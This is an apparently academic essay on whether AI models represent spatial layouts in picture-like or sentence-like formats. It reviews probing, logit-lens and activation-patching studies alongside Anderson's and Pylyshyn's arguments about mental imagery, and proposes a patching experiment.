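A model can also fail a visual task even though its activations contain the information it needs. Watanabe, Ueda and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Reproduce a Human Mental-Extrapolation Bias in the Watanabe Illusion*, used a figure with a short sloping line at the lower left and a column of 11 dots at the right. The line would hit the top dot if extended with a ruler, but 131 people answered, on average, that it would hit about the fifth. Five vision-language models, including GPT-5.5 Instant and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also chose dots much too low.

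The researchers then looked inside one of the models, Qwen2.5-VL-32B. From the output of its vision encoder, a linear probe could recover the line's angle to within about 2 degrees, and another could recover which dot the line points to with an average error of 0.7 dots. The model's answers were off by 4.2 dots when it counted from the top and 5.6 when it counted from the bottom. Telling the model that the figure was an illusion, or having it reason step by step, made no meaningful difference.

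To find where the error arose, Watanabe and colleagues used the logit lens, a method that converts the activations at each layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. When the model had to complete "The line would hit the", the correct digit, 1, had the highest probability in the middle layers, but 5 overtook it in the later ones. They conclude that the model finds the right answer and then overwrites it. This is possible, but the right answer was always 1, so it might have ranked highest for a reason unrelated to the line. They recommend repeating the test with a figure whose correct dot is in the middle of the column.

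It is also unclear whether Qwen has the same illusion as people. Its errors imply average answers of about 5.2 from the top and 5.4 from the bottom, but for a single dot those numbers should add up to 12. Its answers seem to stay near five whichever end it counts from, as they might if it were guessing near the middle. Such guessing wouldn't explain the results for GPT-5.5 Instant, whose answers were well below the middle dot.

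Whatever the cause of its poor answers, Qwen may still have accurate spatial information. But the answers don't show that any such information is pictorial, because an angle is only a single quantity.

### Drawing without having seen an image

Models trained only on text and code can write programs that draw recognisable pictures. If a drawing is bad, the model may have composed a poor layout or failed to turn a good one into code. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) separated these two abilities in eight open models, using a canvas of 24 by 24 squares.

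In the translation task, the prompt gave the position, size and colour of every shape, and the model only had to write the code. All eight models did this almost perfectly. In the layout task, the prompt named an everyday object, a scene or something else to draw, and the model had to place everything itself. Two vision-language models judged the results. On the stricter judge's scale from 0 to 5, average scores ranged from 1.75 for CodeLlama 34B to 3.57 for GLM-4 32B. Trouble with writing code can't explain that range, though the choice of code mattered a little. Scores were 0.37 higher on average when the models used SVG, a common language for drawings, instead of the researchers' own drawing commands, perhaps because the models had seen a lot of SVG in training.

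Nedungadi and colleagues also looked for a layout in the activations before the model had written any code. They divided the canvas into 36 blocks and trained a probe to predict how often the model would draw in each. For all eight models, the probe did better than a prediction based on the words in the prompt. For two of the models, they also split the layout into a part that other models tended to produce too and a part specific to that model. The probe predicted the shared part fairly well, with R² values of 0.55 and 0.57, but couldn't predict the specific part at all. So before it starts drawing, a model seems to represent roughly where things would go in a typical drawing of "a house on a hill", but not how its own drawing will differ from that.

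This is good evidence of spatial information in models that have never received an image, but it doesn't show that the information is laid out like a picture. The researchers chose the grid of 36 blocks, and a probe could fill it in from a sentence-like record that the house is above the hill. The comparison with the prompt's words is also weak because it ignored word order, so activations that simply captured the prompt's meaning could have done better.

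In a final test, the researchers kept a model's first drawing command and followed it with the model's own second command, either unchanged or with the shape moved to a part of the canvas that the original drawing left empty. GLM-4 32B went on drawing 44% of the time after the unchanged command and 85% after the moved one. Gemma 2 27B did so 2.5% and 41% of the time. The models evidently respond to where the shapes are. Nedungadi and colleagues conclude that models build a drawing as they go rather than just carrying out a fixed plan. But they also say that a model with a plan should treat a misplaced shape as an error to correct, and drawing more shapes could be such a correction. The probe's failure to predict a model's own layout is better evidence against a detailed plan.

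### Why a model has no reaction time

Shepard and Metzler's argument depends on response time, because people need an extra second for each additional 60 degrees of rotation. A language model uses the same layers in every pass, so a single pass has no counterpart to that extra second. Differences in running time mostly reflect the hardware and the amount of text.

One substitute is the layer at which the model settles on an answer. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, applied the logit lens to 18 language models. On questions like what the capital of Illinois is, OLMo-2 13B tended to favour the biggest city (Chicago) in its middle layers and the right answer (Springfield) only later. Adding measures of this kind to the models' final outputs improved predictions of how people responded.

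Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa (2026), in *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning*, used a similar measure on a task closer to mental rotation. A vision network had to pick the odd one out among three images, two of which showed the same object from different viewpoints. People took longer on problems where the network settled on the right answer at a later layer, with a correlation of 0.80. The correlation fell to 0.16 when the researchers controlled for the network's confidence. They caution that the same problems may be difficult for people and the network even if the two solve them differently. For instance, people move their eyes back and forth between the images.

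The other substitute is the number of tokens a reasoning model writes before it answers. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* describes a study in which Andrea de Varda, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues gave seven kinds of problem to people and to reasoning models. Problems that took people longer also tended to take the models more tokens, and puzzles about coloured grids were the most demanding kind for both. Hu and Wang's *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) gives the correlations between people's times and token counts for one of the models, DeepSeek-R1, as 0.57 on average within each kind of problem and 0.97 between kinds.

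Hu and Wang found similar correlations in two other models, and a more specific match between people and the larger model. Carrying a digit reliably slowed people down when an addition was in numerals but not when it was in words, and the larger model's token counts showed the same difference.

However, token counts have serious problems as a stand-in for time. They don't match human times on every task. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) found a match even after allowing for the length of each problem, but *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) found no general match for judgements about invented words. Token counts also depend on how a model learned to write. Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which smaller models learned to imitate the reasoning of larger ones. The smaller models wrote in the same style, but the average correlation with human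 times fell from 0.64 to 0.34.

Even a perfect match would not settle whether the format is iconic or discursive. Since the written reasoning can be faulty even when the answer is right, de Varda infers that the computation is probably abstract and non-linguistic. McCarty and Morales also studied reasoning models, but inferred that language may be enough to solve the tasks. Both inferences draw conclusions about the models' activations from the text they produce.

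Token counts could still show what kind of procedure a model writes out. A model that rotates shapes by calculating coordinates should write more for a 40-degree turn than for a 180-degree turn. Turning the point (2, 1) by 180 degrees only requires changing signs, which gives (−2, −1), while turning it 40 degrees to the left requires sines and cosines and gives about (0.89, 2.05). A model that describes the shape turning little by little should instead write more for 180 degrees.

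To find out whether the activations themselves rotate, researchers would have to measure the orientation those activations represent at successive layers. If a model gradually rotates a shape by 120 degrees within a single forward pass, some layer in between should represent it at about 60 degrees.

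## Why behaviour alone may not identify a format

People take longer to compare two shapes when the rotation between them is larger, and many psychologists have inferred that people rotate an inner picture. Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that answers and response times alone can never establish that the representation is a picture. We can't predict anything from an inner picture until we say what the mind does with it, and a sentence-like representation with suitable processes can yield the same predictions. His argument about people applies equally to language models.

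### Anderson's argument

The argument has four premises:

1. Behaviour depends on a representation together with the processes that use it, so every experiment tests the two as a pair.
2. Behavioural data consist of stimuli, responses and the delays between them.
3. For any such pair, a theorist can construct another that has a different format and gives the same responses, provided that the new format preserves every distinction the old one makes.
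4. The new pair can take a matching step for each step of the old one, so it can also produce the same delays.

If these are right, behavioural data can't identify a format.

Anderson supports the third premise with a construction. Suppose that in the old theory, the mind encodes a stimulus S as E(S), transforms one representation into another by T, and turns a representation into a response by D. Let f translate each representation into the new format, and let f⁻¹ translate it back. For any representation J in the new format, the new theory uses

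E\*(S) = f(E(S))

T\*(J) = f(T(f⁻¹(J)))

D\*(J) = D(f⁻¹(J)).

The new system can always translate its representation back into the old format, apply T, and translate the result into the new format. To get the same delays, Anderson has to assume that it can complete all three steps as quickly as the old system does T alone. He admits that knowledge of the hardware might rule this out.

In practice, one theory can usually match another's predictions without rebuilding the other's representation at each step. Anderson's example is deciding whether a tilted letter is an R or its mirror image. On one theory, the mind stores the letter as an array of 1s and 0s and turns the array through small angles until it is upright. On the other, the mind stores a description of the letter's lines, with numbers for the letter's orientation, and changes those numbers by the same small angles. Both theories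 predict that the decision takes longer for larger tilts.

Stephen Kosslyn and James Pomerantz thought that rotating in small steps was arbitrary for a description, because reversing relations such as left and right would turn it 180 degrees in one step. Anderson replied that small steps are equally arbitrary for an array, because a computer can turn one by 180 degrees with no more work than by 1 degree. So a language model that writes more about a 180-degree turn than a 40-degree one could still be updating a description a few degrees at a time.

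### Two programs with the same answers and delays

Consider two programs that answer questions about the shelves, such as how many places the book is to the right of the lamp.

The first stores a grid with two rows and six columns and puts each object's initial in a cell. To answer the question, it places a marker on the lamp's cell, moves the marker one cell at a time until it reaches the book's cell, and reports the number of moves. If each move takes a tenth of a second, it answers "four" after 0.4 seconds.

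The second program stores a list of statements, including "The lamp is at place 2 on the lower shelf" and "The marker is at place 2 on the lower shelf." At each step it raises the marker's number by one and checks for a statement that puts the book at the new place. If each step takes a tenth of a second, this program also answers "four" after 0.4 seconds. Both programs take 0.1 seconds for the cup and the lamp, and 0.5 seconds for the cup and the book. Someone who saw only the answers and delays couldn't tell which program had the grid.

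Pylyshyn (2002) similarly argues in *Mental imagery* that nothing about a grid in a computer's memory forces a program to pass through places 3, 4 and 5 on its way from 2 to 6. It could go straight to 6, or subtract 2 from 6. If the program takes longer to cover greater distances, that is only because the programmer added a rule about visiting the places in between, and the same rule works for a list. On a real surface, by contrast, travelling further at the same speed takes longer because of the laws of physics.

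The two programs no longer match if the description says only that the vase is "somewhere to the left" of the radio. The list can store that sentence as it stands, but a single grid has to put the vase in a particular place, and no translation can then recover the original vagueness. The list program can imitate the grid by replacing the vague sentence with a specific one. So a model that stays properly uncertain about the vase can't be using a single ordinary grid, but an overconfident model could still be using a list.

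Anderson doesn't conclude that theories of representation are untestable. Evidence against one combination of format and processes also counts against every other combination that makes the same predictions, so a format experiment can eliminate many theories, even if the remaining theories involve different formats.

### Replies to Anderson

The argument soon drew two critiques, and Anderson responded to both in *Further arguments concerning representations for mental imagery* (1979).

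Zenon Pylyshyn (1988), in *Rules and Representations*, distinguishes weak equivalence, in which two systems give the same outputs for the same inputs, from strong equivalence, in which they also produce those outputs in the same way. If one theory calculated response times from a formula and another derived them from the number of operations performed, psychologists would prefer the second, even if the times were identical.

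This is a good reply to a program that finds the answer at once and then waits for a suitable time. But the list program above does take a step for each place. Buller's *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* defines strong equivalence as a one-to-one match between the intermediate states of two procedures that preserves the order of their steps. By that definition the grid and list programs are strongly equivalent, since each position of the marker in the grid matches one statement about it in the list. Pylyshyn also describes a stricter standard, which requires separate symbols in a theory to correspond to separate properties of the system. That standard could distinguish the programs, but checking it would require evidence beyond answers and delays.

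If their operations match, the two programs may not differ in format. Anderson sympathises with people who find the distinction almost meaningless in that case. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani define format by the transformations a vehicle can undergo, so on their account the formats might not differ if *every* operation on the grid had a counterpart on the list. Two real systems are unlikely to match so completely. To find out whether a place is empty, the grid program reads one cell, while the list program has to check that no statement mentions that place. If we add questions about empty places, one program will need a further rule to keep the delays equal. Varied questions can therefore make a rival theory more and more contrived, but they can't rule it out.

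The other critic, Hayes-Roth (1978), attacked the translation between formats in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, calling it a fallacy to assume that an invertible function connects the states of rival theories. The vague description of the vase shows why this matters. Hayes-Roth also holds that differences in representation can make qualitative differences to performance. This is plausible for a system with limited memory, which might have room for one sentence but not for five grids. So behaviour can rule out a particular format, given particular limits. But to identify the right format, we would have to rule out all the others, including ones nobody has thought of.

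Anderson thinks simplicity might help us choose among the remaining theories by showing how many formats people have, but not which ones. A theory with a single format is simpler because it needs only one set of laws, but having several formats is more efficient. The programming language INTERLISP added arrays and strings to the lists of its predecessor because some computations were very slow with lists alone. For the same reason, Anderson finds it plausible that people have separate formats for spatial, verbal and abstract information.

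Buller doubts that the brain always uses efficient procedures. In a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg, people saw up to six digits and then said whether another digit had been among them. They took longer when there were more digits, but the matching digit's position in the list made no difference. They seem to have searched the whole list, even after finding the digit. Efficiency is an even worse guide to language models, because a model runs every layer even when a shorter computation would be enough. The small network that learned to follow chains of variables also kept an earlier shortcut, so the simplest theory of how it works would be false.

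Anderson made an exception for decisive data about the brain, such as a grid of activity on its surface that matched a picture of an object, but thought such data unlikely. Kosslyn, Thompson and Ganis (2002) consider knowledge about the brain crucial to settling the debate. Some areas of the visual cortex have a layout that matches the retina's, and they are often active when people visualise something. Pylyshyn replies that even if all the findings are correct, they don't show that mental images are picture-like.

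Buller argues that even timing data can't decide between rival programs unless each type of computational state corresponds to a type of brain state. This seems right, because if the same step could use fast machinery on one occasion and slow machinery on another, we could infer little from its duration. Researchers can get internal data much more easily from a language model than from a brain, but they still have to find out which operations the model performs on its activations.

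### Imitating the results of imagery

Pylyshyn describes a box that emits long and short pulses. Two short pulses usually come before a single short one, except after a certain longer sequence. The box is sending English text in Morse code, and the pattern comes from the spelling rule "i before e except after c", so someone who looked for its cause in the wiring would not find it.

Pylyshyn thinks many experiments on imagery don't identify the format of the representations involved. In his view, when people imagine something, they use their tacit knowledge of what it would be like to see it. They may not be able to put this knowledge into words. Their responses then reflect what they know about seeing, whatever the format of that knowledge.

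The main example is an experiment in which Kosslyn and colleagues asked people to memorise a map, focus on one place in their image of it, and press a button when they could "see" another. People took longer when the second place was further away. Pylyshyn and Liam Bannon used a map on which one light went off just as another came on. When people imagined this map and pressed a button once they could see the new light, distance made no difference. It also made no difference when people had to give the compass direction from the second place to the first. Pylyshyn calls an effect cognitively penetrable if it changes in a rational way with people's beliefs or their understanding of the task. He argues that such an effect doesn't come from the fixed machinery of imagery.

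Kosslyn and colleagues deny that tacit knowledge fully explains imagery, and Pylyshyn agrees that there are exceptions. He thinks mental rotation is probably not penetrable, and attributes its timing to limits on working memory and computation. People also take longer to imagine folding paper when it needs more folds. Pylyshyn suggests that they know what one fold does and have to apply that knowledge repeatedly, much as they recite the alphabet to find the fourth letter after M. He suspects that imagery also differs from other reasoning in some way that nobody has yet explained.

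Training on human text strengthens the objection for language models in one respect. Pylyshyn's explanation requires people to know what seeing is like, but not how imagery experiments turn out, and in one study that he cites, people often failed to predict the results. A language model may have learned about both, because its training text probably includes many descriptions of what people see and textbook accounts of mental rotation. A model also determines how much it writes, so if it writes more about larger rotations, it might be imitating a person who is visualising them.

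However, knowing how people behave isn't enough to solve a new problem. A model that has never come across these shelves still has to work out that the cup is below the vase. Tacit knowledge of human behaviour therefore explains human-like patterns of difficulty better than it explains correct answers. It is a poor explanation of patterns that people don't show. If a wider text grid makes it harder for a model to find the letter directly below the V, the model is probably not imitating people, who can just look down the column.

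An experimenter could also test for penetrability, for example by telling the model that people usually find distant objects easier to compare. If this reversed the effect of distance, the model was probably simulating the expected result. If the effect stayed the same, it could still be a pattern learned in training that a prompt can't change.

### Whether content can stay the same

A format experiment depends on changing the format without changing the content. For the shelves, a program can check that two versions allow the same arrangements of objects, but a picture specifies more than the arrangement. Quilty-Dunn quotes Tyler Burge's observation that nobody can draw a line without giving it a length, shape and orientation. Even a plain drawing of the shelves specifies the distance between the letters in millimetres, which the sentences don't specify.

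Not every extra detail comes from the format, though. In Pylyshyn's example, someone who imagines the letter B has to imagine either a capital or a small letter. This may be because imagining a B means imagining what it would be like to see one, and any B we see is one or the other. So if a language model adds details that the text left out, that is weak evidence that it has formed a picture.

Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani summarise two accounts that define format by content, so that the same content cannot come in different formats. For John Haugeland, discursive representations represent elements that stand by themselves, while iconic ones represent elements that are tied to their relations with others. Christopher Peacocke holds that a representation is analogue if it represents magnitudes. Coelho Mollo and Vernazzani define format by vehicles instead, but they also doubt that a photograph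 of a face has the same content as a description of it.

The experiments are still useful on these accounts, but we should describe them differently. The versions only have to support the same answers to the questions, so the experimenter can hold the arrangement of the objects fixed and let other content vary. On Haugeland's account, the experiment would compare two kinds of content and show which kind the model uses more easily for each question, which would still be evidence about format in his sense.

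But the extra content could affect the answers. The experimenter can redraw the shelves with different sizes and spacings to see whether these matter, or add matching details to the sentences. Even if the inputs match perfectly, the model may not represent the same content in both cases. Its representation might leave out the spacing in the drawing, or include something the sentences don't state, such as the lamp being taller than the cup.

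### Other reasons why one format may be easier

An experimenter could offset a language model's greater practice with prose by inventing two notations, one like sentences and one like a map, and training an open model on equally many examples of each. The model's knowledge of English might still help it with the sentence-like notation. Training small models from scratch on only the two notations would avoid this, but large models might behave differently. Practice could also be why a model has a particular internal format. In that case, removing the effects of practice would remove part of what the experimenter wants to measure.

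Tokenisation can disrupt a grid's layout. Written without spaces, the upper shelf is `V....R` and the lower one is `CL...B`. If the tokeniser keeps the letters separate but merges each run of dots into one token, the R is the third token in its row, while the B directly below it is the fourth. The experimenter should choose symbols that always become one token each, check this with the model's own tokeniser, and repeat the test with other symbols. This keeps the columns aligned, but some symbols may still be more familiar to the model than others.

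The versions may also differ in length. The four sentences about the shelves contain 41 words, while the grid has 12 symbols. With twenty shelves of twenty places, the grid would have 400 symbols, but a few sentences could still describe five objects. The experimenter can choose a layout that makes the lengths similar, such as four shelves of ten places, or pad the shorter version. Padding with blank images made almost no difference in the experiment that replaced words with pictures. But versions of equal length may still require different amounts of search, because most of the symbols in such a grid are dots, while most of the words in the sentences matter.

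With images, the encoder may lose information before the language part of the network receives it. Suppose it conveys each object's position correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, and any error makes the answer wrong. A model that reasoned perfectly would still get only 0.95² ≈ 90% of questions about two objects right, and 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of questions that depend on all five, such as which object has nothing directly above or below it. An experimenter could easily mistake this difference for an effect of format on reasoning.

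One control is to analyse only the drawings that the model describes correctly. Those may be the easiest drawings, however, and a model that can describe an object's position when asked may still not use that information in its reasoning. Text grids avoid the image encoder, but they can't show how a model reasons from pictures.

Models also write different amounts for different input formats, as Qwen3-VL-8B did with arithmetic problems. Asking for an immediate answer removes this difference, but it tests only what a model can do without writing, and a model trained to reason at length may do unusually badly. Giving every version of a problem the same limit on written reasoning is less restrictive, but it doesn't control what the model writes. With a 200-token limit, a model given sentences might turn them into a grid, while the same model given a grid might count its columns. Its scores could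 then differ because the written procedures differ, even if its activations had the same format in both cases.

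## Comparing activations across formats

A model that answers equally well from sentences and from a text grid may turn both into the same internal state, or it may reach the answer in two separate ways. Its scores can't distinguish these possibilities, but with an open model, researchers can record the activations for each format, compare them, and copy some from one run into the other. Anderson's argument doesn't cover this evidence because it concerned only answers and response times.

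### Numbers in two notations

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" They tested seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. When both numbers were in the same notation, models chose the larger one every time. When one was in decimal notation and the other in scientific notation, the seven models were right only 50% to 70% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. (GPT-4.1, a larger model, scored 94%.)

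Despite these scores, the small models may put the two notations on a common scale. A linear probe trained on both notations recovered the logarithms of the numbers from Mistral-7B's activations with an R² above 0.998. The median error in the numbers themselves was 2.3%, but it was 19% in text from real scientific papers. A second kind of probe used the activations at the end of the question to predict which of the two numbers was larger, and was right 93.5% to 98.9% of the time, depending on the model.

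The second probe could have succeeded even if the models had not compared the numbers, because a linear probe can subtract one logarithm from the other if the activations contain both. But in four of the seven models, the second probe did much better on close numbers than a probe that estimated the ratio between them, so those models probably had compared the numbers.

Yuchi and colleagues suggest that the models answered badly because the information arrives too late, since the best probes for scientific notation were near the top of the network. The prompt may also have contributed. It contained one worked example, unlike the prompt used for the probes, and Llama-2 and Mistral almost always chose the second number, regardless of the values. Whatever the cause, the study shows that a model can do badly across two formats even though its activations contain the information it needs.

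The study doesn't show that the models use this information, because the researchers didn't change any activations while the models were answering. They also fine-tuned the models to make the comparison easier for a probe to read. Average accuracy was 94.8% with this method, compared with 91.6% with ordinary fine-tuning. This suggests that better internal comparisons help, but the fine-tuning may also have changed how the models produce their answers.

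Nor does a probe that works for both notations show that they share a code. Let *m* be the logarithm of a number, and suppose that the activations are

decimal: (*m*, 0)

scientific: (0, *m*).

The notations have nothing in common here, but a probe trained on both can add the two components and recover *m* perfectly. Training the probe on one notation and testing it on the other is stricter, but it can fail even when there is a shared code. Suppose that the activations are

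decimal: (*m*, 0, *m*)

scientific: (0, *m*, *m*).

The third component is shared. Training a probe only on decimals does not favor this component over the first, so the probe might average the two. It would then give *m* for decimals but only *m*/2 for scientific notation. In the actual study, a probe trained on decimals had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and a probe trained on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on decimals. This partial transfer could come from a shared component or from a looser resemblance. To find out which, researchers would have to change the suspected shared component and check whether the model's comparisons change in both notations.

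Activations for two formats can also have the same arrangement but occupy different regions. When Hu and colleagues plotted activations for the numbers 1 to 9 from the older model BERT, digits and number words occupied separate regions, but the numbers had similar relations to one another in both. Researchers should therefore subtract each format's average activation before comparing formats.

### Languages, code and images in one model

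*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) proposes that a model's middle layers place inputs with similar meanings close together, whether the inputs are English, Chinese, code, images or sound. The name comes from a theory that one region of the brain integrates information from different senses. In their tests, English sentences were closer to their Chinese translations than to unrelated Chinese sentences, and "5+3" was closer to "two plus six" than to expressions with other values.

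Their most relevant test of format used sentences such as "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake." In most of the models, the activations were closer to those for a logical formula with Eleanor as the seller than to those for the same formula with the names swapped. Both formulas contain the same words, so the similarity must partly reflect who did what.

They also tested whether models use this common space. Given "4=1+", a model normally writes "3". The researchers took the difference between the activations for the English words "two" and "three" and added it to the activations at the plus sign. In up to 90% of cases or more, the model then wrote "2" followed by "+1". The "2" shows that a direction found in English words affects arithmetic in digits. The "+1" is weaker evidence, because a model that has already written "4=1+2" has to add 1 to make the equation true.

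When Llama-3 reads Chinese, the logit lens often decodes English words from its middle layers. The logit lens turns any activations into word probabilities, even map-like ones, so these words don't show that the shared code is sentence-like.

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) give stronger evidence for a shared code. One prompt asked Llama 2 to translate a word such as "book" from German into Italian, and another to translate "lemon" from French into Chinese. They copied the activations at the end of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. When they copied an early layer, the model still gave the Chinese word for lemon. When they copied one of layers 12 to 16, it tended to say "limone", the Italian for lemon, and when they copied a later layer, it tended to say "libro", the Italian for book. The model therefore determines the language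 of its answer before it determines the concept.

Dumas and colleagues then averaged the activations for one concept across several languages and used the average in a translation prompt. If each language had its own code for *lemon*, the average should have been a useless mixture, but the model translated better with it. This is good evidence that the languages share a code for such words. But a sentence about a lemon and a map with a lemon on it could both use that code, so the result doesn't show how the model combines *lemon* with other concepts.

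The evidence for shared representations is weaker for spatial relations. An and colleagues found information about relative position at nearly the same layers of Qwen in English, Chinese and Arabic, but the features that mattered most overlapped little across the languages. The true overlap may be larger, because the tool that finds such features can split one feature into several (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*).

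*Same Task, Different Circuits* by Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) comes closest to a full format experiment with activations. The researchers gave three vision-language models five tasks in matching text and image versions. In one task, the model had to name the colour of an object from its position in a scene. For each version, they found the attention heads and individual units that contributed most to the answer. On average, only 18% of these components were the same for text and images.

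They then exchanged components between the two versions. The components that processed the question or produced the answer were interchangeable, even though the two versions mostly used different ones. Exchanging the components that processed the scene did as much damage as substituting random ones. The activations for an image became more like those for the matching text in later layers, but by then the model had already passed on most of the information about the scene. Copying the later activations into earlier layers raised accuracy on images by 4.6 points on average, which closed about a third of the gap with text. On the spatial task, the gains were only 0.6, 4.0 and 1.5 points.

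So images and text seem to reach a partly common code, and images reach it late. We can't tell from this whether the early code for images is picture-like or the later one is sentence-like. Activations for images may come to resemble those for text because both become something like a map.

Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, report preliminary work at Anthropic on pictures made from text. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to eyes in prose, in SVG drawings and in faces made of typed characters. It responds to an "@" as an eye only when enough of the face comes before it to make that reading likely. When the researchers turned down a "smile" feature in a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model drew a frown, and when they turned it down half as strongly, the model drew a straight mouth. We would expect this graded change from an analogue code, but it concerns only one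 property of one part of a face. Tarng and colleagues leave open whether the model pictures an image before drawing it.

### Separately trained models

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed a more ambitious hypothesis about models trained entirely separately. Their Platonic representation hypothesis is that as models improve, they converge on a common representation of reality, even if one learns from text and another from images. One way to test this is to take many captioned photographs and compare each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in a vision model with its caption's ten nearest neighbours in a language model. If four of the ten match, the score for that pair is 0.4.

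*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) found that the average score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 image-caption pairs to 0.008 with 15 million. In a small collection, both models may match one car with another because there are few cars. In a large one, the vision model may match a car with one seen from the same angle, while the language model matches its caption with one about the same make. Models trained on the same kind of data kept agreeing with each other as the collection grew. The paper concludes that vision and language models share broad categories but not a detailed representation.

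Measures of similarity can also rise by chance as models grow. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, corrected for this by measuring how much similarity remained when they shuffled the pairs. After the correction, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The same items were still neighbours across models, but the distances between them did not match.

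*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the important difference is between connections and distances, rather than between neighbourhoods and the whole. The researchers linked all the items in each model with the shortest possible network and counted the links that two models shared. This large-scale agreement survived the correction and generally increased with the models' ability, but it became much weaker when the links also had to have similar lengths.

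A lack of agreement on distances isn't evidence against an iconic format, since the London Underground map distorts distances and is still a map. A list of sentences could also record which things are alike, so agreement on neighbours isn't evidence for an iconic format. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that similarity alone may not determine what a state represents, and suggests studying what representations do in tasks. A format experiment can do this, and because one model receives every version, it avoids comparing different models.

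### An experiment with the shelves

The experiment needs an open model that accepts images. Researchers would generate several thousand layouts like that of the five objects on the shelves and present each one as sentences, coordinates, a text grid and a plain drawing. A program would check that all four versions fit the same arrangement and no other.

Every version would end with the same key: "C = cup, L = lamp, B = book, R = radio, V = vase." The key repeats each object's name after the model has received the whole layout. In the sentences, the word "lamp" first appears near the beginning, before the model has any information about the radio or the vase. The order of the key should vary between layouts but stay the same across the formats of each layout.

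Next, the researchers would measure the model's behaviour by asking it questions that differ in distance and in the number of sentences they depend on, and requiring immediate answers. This would test the predictions about difficulty and show which formats the model can use at all. If the model can't answer questions about a drawing, a failed patch from that drawing would mean little.

Researchers would then train a probe at each layer on the sentence versions to predict an object's row and column from the activation at its token in the key. They would test the probe on grids, coordinates and drawings of new layouts, and repeat this for every pair of formats. They would also check whether the sentences' activations are closer to the activations for the matching grid than to those for a grid with the cup and lamp swapped. Both grids contain the same letters, so familiarity with the letters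 couldn't explain a difference.

The most informative step is to patch activations from one format into another. In the original sentences, the cup is in column 1, the lamp in column 2 and the book in column 6, all on the lower shelf. Suppose that the model also receives this grid:

```
. . R . . V
. C . L B .
```

The researchers copy the activations for the lamp, at its token in the key, from the grid run into the sentence run. They then ask how many places one object is to the right of another. There are at least four possible results:

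| | No effect | One statement changes | The lamp moves | The grid's answers carry over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From cup to lamp | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| From lamp to book | 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| From cup to book | 5 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

If the lamp's activations contain the statement that the lamp is two places to the right of the cup, the patch replaces that statement and leaves the others unchanged. The book is still four places from the lamp, which puts it 2 + 4 = 6 places from the cup, beyond the end of the shelf. If the activations contain the lamp's position, the patch moves the lamp to column 4 and leaves the other objects where they were, so the lamp's relations to both the cup and the book change. The table's last column covers the case where the patch copies the whole layout or its answers.

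Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, used this kind of design to study how models remember pairs. In one example, the model reads that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and must say what Tim loves. The researchers patch in activations from another text, which lists Ann second, says she loves pie and asks what she loves. If these activations carry her place in the list, the model should answer "jam". If they carry her name, it should answer "ale", and if they point directly to what she loves, "pie".

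Models used all three. In lists of 20 groups with three linked items each, a group's place in the list determined the answer near the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers, though many other answers were close to the right place. The signals for the name and the direct pointer were sharp. However, "pie" was also the correct answer in the other text, so the patch might have carried over a finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed a further experiment to rule that out. On the shelves, this problem is easier to detect because the grid's own answers form a separate pattern.

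The last step tests the shared code more precisely. Instead of copying everything at the lamp's token, the researchers would average the activations for lamps in column 4 across many grids, subtract the average for lamps in column 2, and add the difference to the sentence run. They would compare this with an edit calculated from sentences and with a random edit of the same size. Suppose that the edit from sentences gives the predicted answers 80% of the time, the edit from grids 60% and the random edit 5%. Then

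(60 − 5)/(80 − 5) ≈ 73%

of the effect carries across formats. A figure near 100% would be strong evidence for a common code, and a figure near zero would suggest separate codes. The edit should also work for other objects, since otherwise it may be specific to lamps.

### What the results would mean

The discursive view would gain support if researchers could change one statement, or one constituent of a statement, and leave the rest intact. Such a change can make a list of sentences contradict itself, whereas a single layout can't put a book in two places. The view would lose support if, in every format, every successful edit to one relation also adjusted all the others.

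Replacing the lamp with a clock in the same place would also show that the representation has separable constituents. But this is weaker support for the discursive view, because the markers on a map can be replaced too. The result would mainly be evidence against a picture-like representation.

The iconic view predicts that several relations will change together and gradually. Suppose researchers gradually move the lamp's activations from column 2 to column 4. Halfway, the lamp should be two places from the cup and three from the book. At the end, it should be three from the cup and two from the book. The two distances should always add up to five, because the cup and the book have not moved.

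The researchers should leave column 3 out when they calculate the path, because inserting the average activations for column 3 would probably make the model put the lamp there even if the columns were six unrelated symbols. They should fit a smooth curve through the other five columns and test the point where column 3 ought to be. If the model then puts the lamp in column 3, it uses the order and spacing of the columns. If its answers jump from column 2 to column 4, or become nonsense between them, the code for position is probably not analogue.

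Even a perfect result wouldn't distinguish a map from a list of coordinates if the list represented its numbers by analogue quantities. Researchers could get some further evidence by testing what parts the representation has. A layout might have a component for each place, including the empty ones, so that if column 4 were empty, copying its component would also copy its emptiness. If the objects were coloured, a picture-like component should carry an object's identity, colour and place together. If researchers could easily change the lamp's colour alone, as they could replace the word "red", that would count against a picture.

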